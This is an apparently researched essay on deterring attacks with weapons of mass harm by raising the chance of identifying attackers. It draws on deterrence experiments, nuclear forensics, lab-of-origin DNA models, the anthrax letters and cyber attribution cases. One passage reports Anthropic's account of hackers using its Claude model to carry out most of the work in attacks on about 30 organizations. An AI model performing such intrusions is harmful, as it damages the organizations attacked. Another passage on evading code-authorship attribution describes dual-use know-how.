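In the condition *p* × *C* > *G*, a 10 percent increase in the chance of punishment has the same effect as a 10 percent increase in its cost. Real criminals do not seem to treat the two alike. The criminologist Daniel Nagin, who wrote the standard reviews of this research, concluded in *Deterrence* (2013) that changes in police presence consistently deter crime, while lengthening already long prison sentences has at most a modest effect. In a later chapter, also called *Deterrence*, he narrowed the claim, writing that crime is deterred by the certainty of apprehension rather than the severity of what follows. The National Institute of Justice, a US government research agency, draws on his work when it advises that even draconian punishment is ineffective if criminals think they will probably get away with it.

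Long sentences may deter so little because the added years are far away. Suppose an offender cares 10 percent less about each year than about the one before. Extending a 20-year sentence by 10 percent, to 22 years, then makes it only about 3 percent worse to him, because the extra years begin two decades later. A 10 percent higher chance of being caught raises the expected punishment by 10 percent.

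Detection also appears to cost less than harsher punishment. Doleac estimates that preventing one more serious crime costs less than $600 through DNA profiling and about $7,600 through longer sentences. The first figure covers only adding profiles to an existing database and leaves out the loss of privacy. Even so, the gap is wide enough that Bentham's advice to compensate for uncertain punishment with harsher punishment looks like poor value.

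These deterrent effects depend on what offenders believe about the risk of punishment. *Arrested Development*, a critique of the deterrence literature, reports that several studies have compared people's estimates of that risk with the actual risk, and that none found any relationship. The DNA results are probably an exception because people know when a police officer has taken a sample from their mouth. Potential attackers get no such reminder when a forensic laboratory improves.

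### Games in which the evidence may be wrong

Evidence about who caused a cyberattack or an outbreak may be much less reliable than a DNA match, which rarely points to the wrong person. Economists study punishment based on doubtful evidence with the "public goods game". Each player receives some money and can keep it or put it into a common fund. Each unit contributed pays out more than one unit in total, but all the players split the payout equally, so the contributor gets back less than he put in. The group earns the most if everyone contributes, even though each player would earn more by keeping his own money. In many versions, players can then pay to punish someone by reducing his earnings. When everyone can see who contributed, this option usually raises contributions.

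In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni studied punishment based on unreliable evidence. They had 192 students in Bonn play in groups of four for ten rounds. Each player received 20 units a round to keep or contribute to a shared fund, which paid every member 0.4 units for each unit contributed. Players then saw a figure for what each of the others had contributed. Depending on the group, this figure was correct 100, 90 or 50 percent of the time, and otherwise random. A player could spend one unit to deduct three from another player. The students earned about 14 euros on average.

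Players punished more often when the evidence was poor, although Grechenig and colleagues had expected them to hold back. Players punished on 13 percent of their opportunities when the figures were always correct, 18 percent when they were correct nine times in ten, and 25 percent when half of them were random. Individual punishments became slightly milder, but not enough to offset the increase in frequency.

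A small amount of error barely reduced cooperation. Average contributions were 16.8 units with perfect information and 16.4 with 90 percent accuracy. At 50 percent accuracy they fell to 11.3, which was not significantly higher than the 8.8 units that players contributed when nobody could punish. Players in the 50 percent groups also earned less, 31.2 units a round compared with 35.3 in the groups without punishment, so they would have done better if they had never punished.

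The model of Baliga and colleagues helps explain this. In it, deterrence depends on how much an offense raises the chance of punishment. When the figures are accurate, a player who contributes nothing always appears to have contributed nothing. When half the figures are random, he is only about 48 percentage points more likely to appear that way than a generous player is. The incentive to contribute would therefore shrink by about half even if the others punished exactly as before.

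Punishing the wrong players also lowered contributions. For each point of punishment, players who had contributed less than average raised their next contribution by about 0.7 units, while those who had contributed at least the average cut theirs by almost 0.5. A point spent on a contributor therefore cancelled roughly two thirds of the increase from a point spent on a free-rider. Players reacted about the same way whether the evidence was good or bad, so Grechenig and colleagues found no sign that people forgive a punishment because the punisher might have been misled.

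Ten rounds may be too few for punishment to benefit a group, since its members spend money punishing free-riders before they gain from the resulting cooperation. Ambrus and Greiner (2011), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, ran a 50-round game with 339 students in Sydney, who earned about 29 Australian dollars each. Players in groups of three either kept 20 tokens or contributed all of them, which paid 10 tokens to every member. In half of the groups, a player who contributed had a 10 percent chance of being publicly recorded as a non-contributor, but non-contributors were always recorded correctly. Some groups could not punish, some had ordinary punishment that took three tokens for each one spent, and some had severe punishment that took six.

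| Average tokens per player per round | Contributions, accurate records | Earnings, accurate records | Contributions, 10 percent errors | Earnings, 10 percent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 5.6 | 22.8 | 4.0 | 22.0 |
| Ordinary punishment | 12.4 | 23.7 | 9.6 | 19.1 |
| Severe punishment | 17.6 | 25.5 | 16.0 | 23.5 |

With accurate records, earnings rose with the severity of punishment. When the records contained errors, ordinary punishment left players worse off than no punishment, although the difference was statistically significant in only one of Ambrus and Greiner's two main tests. Severe punishment produced a lot of cooperation. Compared with groups that could not punish, extra contributions added about 6 tokens per player per round, but punishing and being punished used up about 4.5. The remaining gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

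The contribution rates in this game can be used to calculate what share of the players who looked guilty were innocent. With ordinary punishment and errors, players contributed 48 percent of the time. Out of 100 decisions, 52 were real failures to contribute and about 5 were contributions that the record missed, so roughly 8 percent of the players who looked guilty were innocent. With severe punishment, players contributed 80 percent of the time. That left 20 real failures and 8 false ones, so 29 percent of those who looked guilty were innocent. The share rose because fewer players were guilty, not because the records were less accurate. At the same error rate, an accusation is weaker evidence of guilt when punishment deters more people.

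Severity clearly mattered here, which seems to conflict with the research on prison sentences. This is probably because players were already punishing free-riders regularly, so each increase in severity was almost sure to reach them. A player who kept the 20 tokens gained 10 before any punishment. With errors in the records, keeping them also raised his expected punishment by about 5 tokens under the ordinary system and 7.6 under the severe one. Harsher punishment has much less effect when it is rare. In a similar game whose rules made enforcement unlikely, Sousa (2010) found that the threat of punishment could not sustain cooperation.

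In both games, the punishers had themselves lost money to free-riders. Outsiders may be more careful. In *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt*, Baumann and Friehe had third parties decide whether to punish players who might have taken something from someone else. The quality of the evidence affected how often they punished, but the amount of harm did not. The potential takers responded strongly to the chance of punishment but not to its size. This somewhat supports leaving the decision to a court or another body that the attack did not injure, though victims may not agree to that. In *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2016) let players choose whether to live under a central punisher. Its popularity depended heavily on how well players could observe each other and on whether punishment was falling on people who had cooperated.

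### From burglars and students to people planning mass harm

The results of these experiments show that ordinary offenders respond strongly to a higher chance of identification. Nobody in the experiments was trying to kill thousands of people, and several features of the evidence make it look too optimistic about deterring someone with that aim.

A large average reduction in crime can still leave many offenders. Of every 1,000 men whom the Danish police registered, about 65 avoided a conviction in the following year that they would otherwise have received, and about 88 were convicted anyway. Anker and colleagues estimated the relationship between crime and the chance of being caught from a change of a few percentage points, so nobody knows whether it holds over a much wider range. If it did, doubling the chance of being caught from 40 to 80 percent would eliminate about 85 percent of crime.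 That would greatly benefit a city, but it would be little comfort if the remaining 15 percent involved a weapon that needs to work only once.

A DNA database identifies only people whose profiles are in it, and a biologist with no criminal record would usually be missing. The strong response of first-time offenders is encouraging, but they too entered the database only after police had charged them. Registering everyone would close this gap and might also protect innocent people. Doleac quotes Peter Neufeld, cofounder of the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted prisoners, as saying that a universal database would lead to fewer wrongful convictions. But the state would then hold every citizen's genetic profile before any crime had been committed, which is a large part of what critics of preventive surveillance object to.

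Punishment also worked especially well on men with something to lose. Danish fathers responded more than men without children, relative to how often each group would otherwise have reoffended. A person who has cut all ties and expects to die in the attack has far less to lose than these fathers did.

A different weakness of the laboratory games is that mistakes had only minor consequences. In Bonn, a unit of punishment cost the punisher two and a half euro cents, and the target could not find out who had imposed it. A government that retaliates against another may start a war. Fear of war could make leaders far more cautious than the students were, but anger after a mass killing could have the opposite effect. We cannot tell from games with such small stakes which effect is stronger.

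The problem of false accusations carries over more reliably from these games to mass attacks, and it would be worse there because mass attacks are much rarer than free-riding in a game. Grechenig and colleagues recommend high standards of proof when information is poor, even if this means that nobody gets punished. That is good advice for a group dividing small sums of money, but following it after an attack that nobody could have blocked would mean giving up the only deterrent available, so improving the evidence is the better remedy.

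The findings probably apply best to the suppliers whom Shavell's analysis would hold liable. A seller of laboratory equipment usually has ordinary motives and expects to make many more sales, so he is more like the young men in the Danish register than like a customer who wants to start a pandemic.

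## Tests of how well attackers can be identified

Better evidence would strengthen deterrence, but investigators can only work with what an attack leaves behind. This often helps them trace the source of a weapon, which is easier than identifying the attacker. Nuclear debris may point to the reactor that made the plutonium, a pathogen's DNA to the laboratory that designed it, and network logs to the computer that sent the malicious code. Before retaliating, a government also needs to know who used the plutonium, pathogen or computer, and on whose orders.

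| | Nuclear explosion | Release of an engineered pathogen | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the victim notices | At once | Days or weeks later, if at all | Anywhere from seconds to years later |
| What the attack leaves | Radioactive debris and signals that sensors record | The pathogen's DNA and sometimes a container | Malicious code and logs on the computers involved |
| What investigators compare it with | Samples and records from known facilities | DNA sequences from known laboratories | Code, servers and habits from earlier attacks |
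| What a good match shows | The kind of facility that made the material, and sometimes which one | The laboratory that probably designed the DNA | A computer, an account or a known group of hackers |

Each comparison depends on a collection built before the attack. Investigators can't match debris to a reactor whose plutonium nobody has sampled, or DNA to a laboratory that has never shared a sequence.

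### Nuclear material and debris

Investigators use nuclear forensics to work out where uranium or plutonium came from. Uranium contains different impurities depending on its origin, and enrichment plants leave it with different mixtures of isotopes, which are forms of an element whose atoms differ in weight. Plutonium varies with the reactor that made it and how long it stayed there. Both decay at known rates, so chemists can also calculate when someone last purified a sample. *Nuclear Forensics*, a 2008 report by an American Physical Society and AAAS group that included several retired weapons scientists, judged these differences less specific than fingerprints or human DNA, but sufficient in most cases to rule broad classes of sources in or out.

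According to the 2008 report, responders would know within about an hour of an explosion that it was nuclear. They would need hours to days to find out whether the fuel was uranium or plutonium, a week to months to trace its production history, and weeks to months to work out the bomb's design. Identifying the fuel would still leave many suspects. At the time, 13 countries had either exploded a plutonium bomb or held enough plutonium to build one, and more than 40 had enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb.

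The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, have twice reviewed how well the country could do this work. The National Research Council's *Nuclear Forensics* (2010) reported that in exercises the national laboratories could infer key features of a bomb's design from its debris. But the laboratories knew about the exercises in advance and received relatively good data, and the analysis still took longer than the government wanted.

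Eleven years later, the National Academies' *Restoring and Improving Nuclear Forensics to Support Attribution and Deterrence* (2021) found that techniques had improved and timelines had shortened. It also found that two departments had cut funding in 2017 and 2018, and it warned that the country would lose these skills without steadier support. It again called for exercises without advance notice.

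The same committee found that laboratories calculated and expressed uncertainty in different ways. Suppose one laboratory calls a source "likely" at 60 percent and another only at 90 percent. A president who would retaliate only above 80 percent can't tell from the word alone whether the evidence is strong enough.

Leaders would also be under enormous pressure to name someone quickly, while investigators follow slow procedures to prevent mistakes. A president who acts after two days may know little more than that the bomb contained plutonium. The American Physical Society and AAAS report warned that this pressure could lead to a "mistaken or opportunistic" accusation. The National Academies committee noted that police work and intelligence may matter as much as laboratory work, or more.

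The most recent international exercise, completed in May 2026, tested the easier task of analyzing intercepted material. According to PNNL (2026), an American national laboratory that helped run it, 27 laboratories examined four uranium-bearing materials from a fictional investigation and reported their findings after 24 hours, one week and two months. In the American scenario, a celebrity had received a threatening note and radioactive material. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *What happened when a mock nuclear security crime met its match* (2026) reports that one analysis found uranium silicide in aluminum with traces of titanium, a combination that fits particular types of nuclear fuel.

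These exercises don't give the public an error rate. According to a paper on the conference site of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the organizers keep each laboratory's results confidential and publish only a summary. Confidentiality probably makes laboratories more willing to take part, but it also limits how much the exercises can deter attackers.

A case from Libya shows how hard it can be to reach a firm conclusion even with plenty of material. When Libya gave up its nuclear weapons program, it surrendered nearly two tons of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process. Arms Control Wonk's *North Korea Sold UF6 to Libya* (2005) relays newspaper reports that the US Department of Energy had traced the material to North Korea. One official put the certainty at 90 percent or better. Wolfsthal noted in *Not So Fast* (2005) that American officials had already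 presented what they considered proof to China and South Korea.

The conclusion seems to have come from ruling out Pakistan and other suspects, which works only if the list of suspects is complete. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the source is one of five listed countries, each equally likely, and a 20 percent chance that it is somewhere else. Each listed country then has a 16 percent chance of being the source, and ruling out four of them raises the fifth's chance to only about 44 percent, or 16 / (16 + 20).

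In 2004, an IAEA official said the agency had uncorroborated information about a North Korean supplier but no proof, the Arms Control Association reported. The same article cites American and British intelligence officials as saying that a shipment of uranium hexafluoride went from Pakistan to Libya in 2001. Both accounts could be right, because one country can make uranium and another can pass it on. Someone can also steal uranium and use it, so even a perfect match would show only who made it.

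Nobody has yet had to attribute a nuclear attack by an unknown party. The closest case is a double flash, typical of a nuclear explosion, that an American satellite recorded over the ocean south of Africa on September 22, 1979. Israel and South Africa were suspected, but American aircraft found no radioactive debris. A White House panel concluded in 1980 that the flash was probably not a nuclear explosion. Many intelligence analysts disagreed, and the dispute continues. An explosion in a city would leave far more evidence, but the case shows that even a government with satellites may be unsure whether a nuclear explosion occurred.

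### Tracing engineered DNA to a laboratory

Genetic engineers can usually reach the same result in several ways, and their choices depend on their training, habits and equipment. *The biosecurity benefits of genetic engineering attribution* (2020) calls these choices together a "methodological signature". Researchers have tested whether software can recognize such signatures in plasmids, small rings of DNA that biologists use to carry genes into cells. Their data came from Addgene, a repository where laboratories deposit plasmids under their own names, so the researchers could check every answer the software gave.

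Nielsen and Voigt (2018), in *Deep learning to predict the lab-of-origin of engineered DNA*, trained a neural network on 42,364 sequences from 2,230 laboratories. They found that a laboratory could often be identified only by its combination of design choices, each of which was common on its own.

Two years later, a larger study by Alley, Turpin and colleagues (2020), *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity*, used a text-compression method to find 1,000 short stretches of DNA that recur across plasmids. Their network then processed each plasmid as a series of these stretches, much as a language model processes words. It also used six facts about each plasmid, such as its growth temperature and which antibiotics it resists. The network computed a probability for every laboratory in less than ten seconds.

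*PlasmidHawk improves lab of origin prediction of engineered plasmids using sequence alignment* (Wang, Kille and colleagues, 2021) identified laboratories without a neural network by comparing sequences directly, and could show which parts of a plasmid had produced the match. *Deep metric learning improves lab of origin prediction of genetically engineered plasmids* (Camargo and Soares, 2021) trained a neural network to build a kind of map that places plasmids near the laboratories that made them.

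The most thorough test was a public contest with 299 competing teams, described in *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge* (Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2022). The organizers provided 81,833 plasmids and withheld the answers for 11,351 of them until the end. They kept plasmids derived from one another in the same part of the data, so a team could not score simply by recognizing a modified copy of one it had already seen.

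| Study | Correct laboratory ranked first | Correct laboratory in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and Voigt | 48% | 70% |
| Alley and colleagues | 70.1% | 84.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | 76% | 85% |
| Camargo and Soares | Not in the study's summary | 90% |
| Crook and colleagues, winning team | 81.9% | 94.9% |
| Crook and colleagues, four prizewinners combined | 83.1% | 95.1% |

The studies did not all use the same data, so small differences between their results mean little. BLAST, a standard program that searches for similar sequences, ranked the right laboratory first just over 65 percent of the time on the contest data. Much of the success therefore comes from laboratories reusing their own DNA. These results are several years old, and a current model would probably do better on the same plasmids.

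Even the combined model named the wrong laboratory for about one plasmid in six, so its first choice could not justify an accusation. The model may be more useful for excluding laboratories. The winning team needed a list of 11 names to include the right one 95 percent of the time. To include it 99 percent of the time, the combined model needed 177 of the 1,314 names, compared with 898 for the best earlier model. With the list of 177, investigators could set aside more than 1,100 laboratories, with a 1 percent chance of discarding the right one.

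They would also need to know how far to trust the model's stated confidence. When a well-calibrated model is 80 percent confident, for example, it is right 80 percent of the time. After an adjustment, the confidence of the network of Alley and colleagues differed from its accuracy by an average of 1.6 percentage points. For three of the four prizewinning models in the contest, the average gap was 23.5 points, perhaps because the contest rewarded only rankings. In the model of Baliga and colleagues, an error of that size could easily push a defender past its threshold for retaliating.

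Laboratories missing from the software's training data are a bigger problem. Of the 3,751 laboratories in the contest data, 2,438 had deposited fewer than ten plasmids each, and the organizers pooled them into a single category called "Unknown Engineered". It was the largest category, with 7.5 percent of the plasmids, so the best teams put it in their top ten far more often than it was correct. This raised their overall scores by only about 0.7 points. But a correct answer of "Unknown Engineered" would leave police with thousands of laboratories to search, including any that had never deposited a plasmid.

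The contest did not test models on laboratories missing from the data. If there is a 50 percent chance that the attacker's laboratory is in the database, a model that is right 82 percent of the time for known laboratories would name the right one only 41 percent of the time. Camargo and Soares's method still put the right laboratory in the top ten 76 percent of the time when it used only a tenth of the sequences, which is somewhat encouraging for identifying laboratories with little in the database.

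Even when a laboratory is unknown, it may be possible to identify its country. Alley and colleagues distinguished American plasmids from foreign ones 84 percent of the time. Among 33 other countries, their top three guesses included the right one 88 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for always guessing the three most common countries. More than half of all the plasmids came from the United States, and accuracy was lower for countries with few deposits, so the method is likely to be weakest for countries whose scientists share the least.

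None of the scientists who deposited these plasmids had any reason to hide. Someone preparing an attack might try to conceal a signature or imitate another laboratory's, and the published accuracy figures don't measure how well the software would perform in those cases. Crook and colleagues themselves describe a "gulf" between the contest and practical attribution. An attacker might also use a natural pathogen, which contains no design choices to recognize.

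### The anthrax letters

The investigation of the 2001 anthrax letters remains the most important real test of biological attribution, though the germ was not engineered. Someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American news organizations, postmarked September 18, and to two senators, postmarked October 9. Five people died and 17 others fell ill.

Doctors confirmed the first case, in a Florida photo editor named Robert Stevens, on October 4, sixteen days after the first postmarks. He died the next day. The US health secretary suggested at first that the case was isolated and might have a natural cause, mentioning that Stevens had drunk from a stream. If the attacker had used a disease that is common in Florida and left out the notes, the attack might have gone undetected for much longer.

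The letters praised Allah and threatened America only weeks after the September 11 attacks, so many people suspected al-Qaeda or Iraq. In late October ABC News reported, citing unnamed officials, that tests had found bentonite, an additive it linked to Iraq's weapons program, but the spores contained none. The United States gave other reasons for invading Iraq less than 18 months later, but a false laboratory result could help start a war.

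Scientists soon identified the spores as the Ames strain, which American researchers had studied for years, so attention turned to laboratories in the United States. In August 2002 the attorney general publicly called Steven Hatfill, a former Army researcher, a "person of interest". Hatfill had not sent the letters. He sued, and in 2008 the government settled for about $5.8 million and cleared him.

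Meanwhile, microbiologists noticed that a few of the spores from the letters grew into odd-looking colonies. They found the mutations responsible and developed tests for four of them. The FBI had gathered more than 1,000 samples of the Ames strain from 20 laboratories. Only eight contained all four mutations, and investigators traced all eight to one flask, RMR-1029, at the Army's biodefense laboratory in Fort Detrick, Maryland.

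This narrowed the search to one flask, but more than 100 people had access to its contents. To find a suspect among them, the FBI relied on ordinary detective work, including checking door records to see who had worked alone at night before the mailings. It concluded that the culprit was Bruce Ivins, the scientist in charge of the flask. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, as prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no court ever tested the evidence. The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, more than eight years after the attacks.

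At the FBI's request, a committee of the National Research Council reviewed the science. In February 2011 it reported that the genetic evidence was consistent with flask RMR-1029 as the source but less conclusive than the Justice Department had suggested, because the same mutations could have arisen separately in another culture. The spores in the letters also did not come directly from the flask, since someone had grown them in at least one further step. The committee concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

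This judgment did not clear Ivins. The committee had not assessed the detective work, and the Justice Department replied that its case had never depended on science alone. But the uncertainty remained after an investigation that, according to Alley and colleagues, lasted nearly a decade and cost $100 million. An attacker considering a similar crime might conclude that the FBI never gives up, or that a careful person could go free for seven years.

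Some of that time would be saved today. Alley and colleagues note that satisfactory sequencing of the anthrax genome would have cost $500,000 in 2001, and the price has since fallen enormously. Cheap sequencing would help investigators identify the flask sooner. It would help much less in showing which of the people with access had used the flask, because that depends on records such as the door logs at Fort Detrick.

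### From a computer to a government

Investigators of cyberattacks have more practice because there are so many attacks. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), the security scholars Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan divide the work into levels. At the tactical level, technicians establish how the attackers got in and what their code did. At the operational level, analysts combine this with other information to reconstruct the whole campaign. At the strategic level, leaders and their advisers judge who was responsible and why. Rid and Buchanan write that attribution "is what states make of it". They see it as a matter of degree, rather than as either possible or impossible, and say it depends on skill, time and how much a government cares about the answer.

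Identifying the computer used in an attack, the person who used it and the government responsible requires different kinds of evidence. Logs may lead to the computer. An arrest, a reused password or an informant might identify the person. Linking that person to a government usually requires intercepted messages or sources inside the government. If investigators are 95 percent sure of the computer, 80 percent sure who used it if they have the right computer, and 70 percent sure who gave the orders if they have the right person, they are only about 53 percent sure of all three.

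The last step is especially difficult when criminals and governments work together. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* describes criminal groups whose host countries protect them and may direct them. The groups it describes include government hackers earning extra money. Investigators could not tell from a correct name and address whether one of these hackers was working for the government or for himself.

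In February 1998, intruders broke into American military networks while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq. Some of the traffic came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, and senior officials suspected that Iraq was trying to disrupt the deployment. The FBI called its investigation Solar Sunrise. Within about a month, it had traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California, and Israeli police had arrested an 18-year-old who had coached them.

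Officials suspected Iraq even though nobody had tried to frame it. The evidence they had seen about the attack's route was real, and the timing made Iraqi involvement seem likely. They waited for the investigation, but if they had retaliated within days, they would have punished Iraq for the teenagers' intrusions.

The attackers who targeted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea tried to mislead investigators. On February 9, during the opening ceremony, their malicious software disrupted the organizers' website and wireless network. Private security companies studied the code and soon found similarities to the work of North Korean, Chinese and Russian hackers. The strongest match seemed to be with North Korea's Lazarus Group. In March, the security company Kaspersky reported that information about how the software was built did not fit the code itself, and concluded that someone had forged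 the match with Lazarus Group.

The Washington Post had already reported, about two weeks after the attack, that American intelligence officials blamed Russian military intelligence. In October 2020, 32 months after the attack, American prosecutors charged six Russian officers by name. The false trail had misled outside experts for weeks, but the American government apparently had other sources. If so, the case is good news for governments with large intelligence agencies, but a country that could study only the code might have blamed North Korea.

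We can't estimate from the two cases how often cyber attribution is wrong. We know about them because somebody corrected the mistake. If a false trail still fools everyone, the attribution would appear in the records as correct. The attacker and the innocent party know the truth, but neither is likely to be believed.

### Whether AI makes attackers easier to find

AI can help technicians compare a new attack with thousands of old ones, as the DNA studies do with plasmids. It can also help identify programmers by their coding habits. In *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry* (2015), Aylin Caliskan and colleagues trained software on programming-contest entries, and it picked the correct author from 1,600 people 94 percent of the time.

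That accuracy can fall sharply when someone tries to hide. In *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (2019), Erwin Quiring, Alwin Maier and Konrad Rieck automatically changed the style of programs without changing what the programs did. The accuracy of two attribution methods fell from over 88 percent to 1 percent. The programs were contest entries, which are a simpler problem than a real attack, where investigators can also study servers, payments and timing. But the result is a good reason not to expect the accuracy figures for DNA to hold against someone who is hiding.

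AI also changes the evidence when attackers aren't deliberately disguising it. Code written by a language model reflects the model's style more than the user's. Fluent machine translation removes the odd phrases that used to hint at an attacker's native language. Biological design software may have a similar effect on engineered DNA, since a designer who lets the software make more of the choices leaves fewer personal traces.

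An attacker who uses a company's AI model gives that company a record of the attack. In November 2025 the AI developer Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude model to do most of the work in attacks on about 30 organizations. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, investigated for about ten days, banned the accounts and notified the victims it had identified. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese government, but published little technical evidence that outsiders could use to check the attribution.

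The company could see instructions that the victims could not, which may reveal what an attacker wanted as well as what the code did. It loses this advantage if attackers run a downloadable model on their own machines. So AI may make careless attackers easier to identify and careful ones harder, but there is not yet enough evidence to say which effect is larger. The chance of punishment could rise on average but fall for the most dangerous attackers.

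Anthropic's success also depended on preventive surveillance, because it caught the hackers by monitoring how customers used its model during the campaign. A company that opened stored conversations only after an attack would not have stopped the campaign.

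## What states did when they could be identified

Governments have more to lose from retaliation than lone individuals do, but they also have more ways to hide. They can give a weapon to terrorists, for example, or hire strangers to start fires. Their behavior over the past few decades is a rough test of whether the risk of being identified restrains them.

### Handing a bomb to terrorists

After September 11, 2001, many American officials feared that a hostile state would secretly give a nuclear weapon to a terrorist group, and this fear became one of the main arguments for invading Iraq. In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, Lieber and Press (2013) asked whether such a state could expect to stay anonymous. Giving terrorists the weapon makes sense only for a leader who fears retaliation and thinks he can avoid it, because a leader who did not care about retaliation could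 launch the weapon himself.

Nobody has data on the aftermath of nuclear terrorism, so the study used data on ordinary terrorism. The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism* describes the study's database as covering more than 18,000 attacks between 1998 and 2008. Leah's (2013) review of the study, *Article Review 25*, puts the share of attacks with an identified attacker at 40 to 45 percent, depending on how one codes the cases.

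The share rises with the number of deaths. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) gives 40 percent for attacks that killed at most four people and 73 percent for those that killed more than 100. *The Sham of All Fears* (2013), Lieber and Press's summary for a political science blog, gives 97 percent (36 of 37) for attacks that killed at least ten people in the United States or a major ally.

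Thirty-seven attacks is a small sample. If each were an independent trial, a true rate as low as 86 percent would still be compatible with the result at the 95 percent level. But even a much lower rate should be enough to deter an attack here, because the punishment would be so large.

Governments probably identify the worst attackers more often because they search harder for them. The Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, a policy brief by Lieber and Press, credits past successes to intercepted phone calls, informants, routine police work and tips from allies. Nuclear forensics plays a small part in their argument. Lieber and Press also complain that officials who publicly lament gaps in forensics encourage enemies to think they can attack anonymously. They are right that deterrence depends on what attackers believe, but a government that never admits these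 gaps will struggle to get money to close them.

Lieber and Press argue that once the terrorists were identified, it would be easy to work out which state gave them the bomb. A leader would entrust such a mission only to a competent group that he had worked with for years, and most terrorist groups have only one or two state sponsors. Pakistan, for example, would be unlikely to risk its survival by giving a bomb to Hezbollah, which Iran sponsors. In 2013 Pakistan was also the only state sponsor of terrorism that had a nuclear weapon or enough material to make one. The United States put North Korea back on its list of state sponsors in 2017, so there may now be two suspects.

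### Why ordinary terrorism may be a poor guide

The 97 percent figure applies to terrorist groups, which often want people to know what they did, while a secret sponsor wants to stay hidden. Lieber and Press offer good reasoning for how to identify the sponsor once the group is known, but no comparable success rate.

Identifying an attacker can be slow, as it was after the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, which killed 270 people in December 1988. Investigators first suspected a Palestinian group with ties to Syria and Iran, but almost three years later American and British prosecutors charged two Libyan intelligence agents. A database that records only the final attribution cannot show whom an angry government would have attacked in the first month. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, the Spanish government blamed the Basque separatist group ETA within hours, but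 the bombers were Islamists.

A single hidden transfer may also leave less evidence than a campaign of bombings. Intelligence agencies can tap the phones of a group that attacks repeatedly and recruit its members as informants, but only a handful of officials might know about a one-time transfer. Lieber and Press reply that a nuclear attack would set off an unprecedented search. Leah agrees that the culprit would probably be easier to find than after an ordinary bombing, because nuclear material has so few sources. But she adds that the source might be an individual such as A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear technology abroad.

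A reader of the blog post asked whether a government could blame the transfer on a small, expendable part of its own security forces. Press replied by imagining an adviser proposing this to Iran's supreme leader, and predicted that the adviser would be hanged. The plan relies on enraged enemies showing mercy because the bomb might have been stolen. This seems a good answer when a leader is planning the attack, but it offers no protection against a real theft.

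The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation considers theft the more likely danger. It estimates that the world has about 1.39 million kilograms of highly enriched uranium. By the common rule of thumb of 25 kilograms per weapon, that is enough for more than 55,000 bombs, so a thief would need only a tiny fraction of it. Threatening the state that lost the material would not deter the thieves, but it might make that state guard its stocks better. Liability could similarly make a seller of laboratory equipment check its customers.

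There is a strong case that a stable government would not make a deliberate transfer, mainly because even a modest chance of being identified would deter it. This reasoning doesn't apply to smaller attacks that bring milder punishments, which governments often carry out.

### Deterring a hacker whose name nobody knows

Lieber and Press found that attribution of terrorism improves as the stakes rise. Lindsay argues in *Tipping the Scales*, a 2015 article, that the same is true of cyberattacks, even though they seem a much better way to stay anonymous. Egloff, in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, calls attribution tedious but writes that states have become better at it and that, contrary to conventional wisdom, much of the significant activity has been attributed.

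*Deterring Cyber Coercion* (Blagden, 2020) argues that a victim can sometimes retaliate without knowing who attacked it, if the attack was meant to coerce, that is, to change the victim's behavior by imposing costs. To coerce a victim, an attacker must reveal what change it wants, and this shows the victim what the attacker values and so what to threaten. The paper's main example is Stuxnet, malicious code that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities and came to light in 2010. Iran could not be sure whether the United States, Israel or another ally was responsible, but all of them cared about the security of America's allies in the Middle East, which Iran could threaten.

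This works only if an attacker can protect the shared interest by holding back. Suppose five states share an interest, and the victim harms it after an attack by any of them. If four never attack, the fifth can avoid the punishment entirely by not attacking. If there is a 50 percent chance that one of the four will attack anyway, holding back lowers the fifth state's risk of punishment only from 100 to 50 percent, and the threat is half as strong. The same logic applies in the model of Baliga and colleagues, where the punishment that an attack adds is what deters the attacker.

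Blagden accepts that his approach could harm innocent states and civilians, and that a third party could stage an attack to start a war between two others. He suggests that a framed state could show its innocence by publicly giving up whatever it gained from the attack. This would require time and some trust, both of which may be scarce after a serious attack. He also largely excludes people who hack for fun or money, because they make no political demand.

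The threat of punishment can fail to deter a government for three reasons. The victim may not know who attacked, may know but have no way to hurt the attacker, or may have a way and decide not to use it. Better investigation helps only in the first case. *Beyond Denial*, the Stimson Center's report on cyber deterrence (Siebens and Pytlak, 2025), mostly blames a lack of political will. It notes that private companies can help identify attackers, but only governments can impose sanctions or retaliate diplomatically.

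### China and the theft of trade secrets

In February 2013, the security company Mandiant publicly traced years of hacking against American companies to a unit of the Chinese army. Attribution alone stopped the hackers for about three months, and then they resumed.

The American government then turned to criminal charges and the threat of sanctions. In May 2014 prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with stealing secrets from American companies and a labor union. In April 2015 President Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on people and companies that profited from such thefts. That August, weeks before President Xi Jinping was due in Washington, newspapers reported that the Obama administration was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies. China sent a senior security official to negotiate. On September 25 the two presidents announced that neither government would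 carry out or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage.

The security company FireEye, which had bought Mandiant, reported in June 2016 that intrusions by the Chinese groups it tracked had fallen from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than 10. This is probably the best evidence that a threat of punishment has restrained a government's hackers. Everyone had known since 2013 who was responsible, but the expected punishment increased afterwards.

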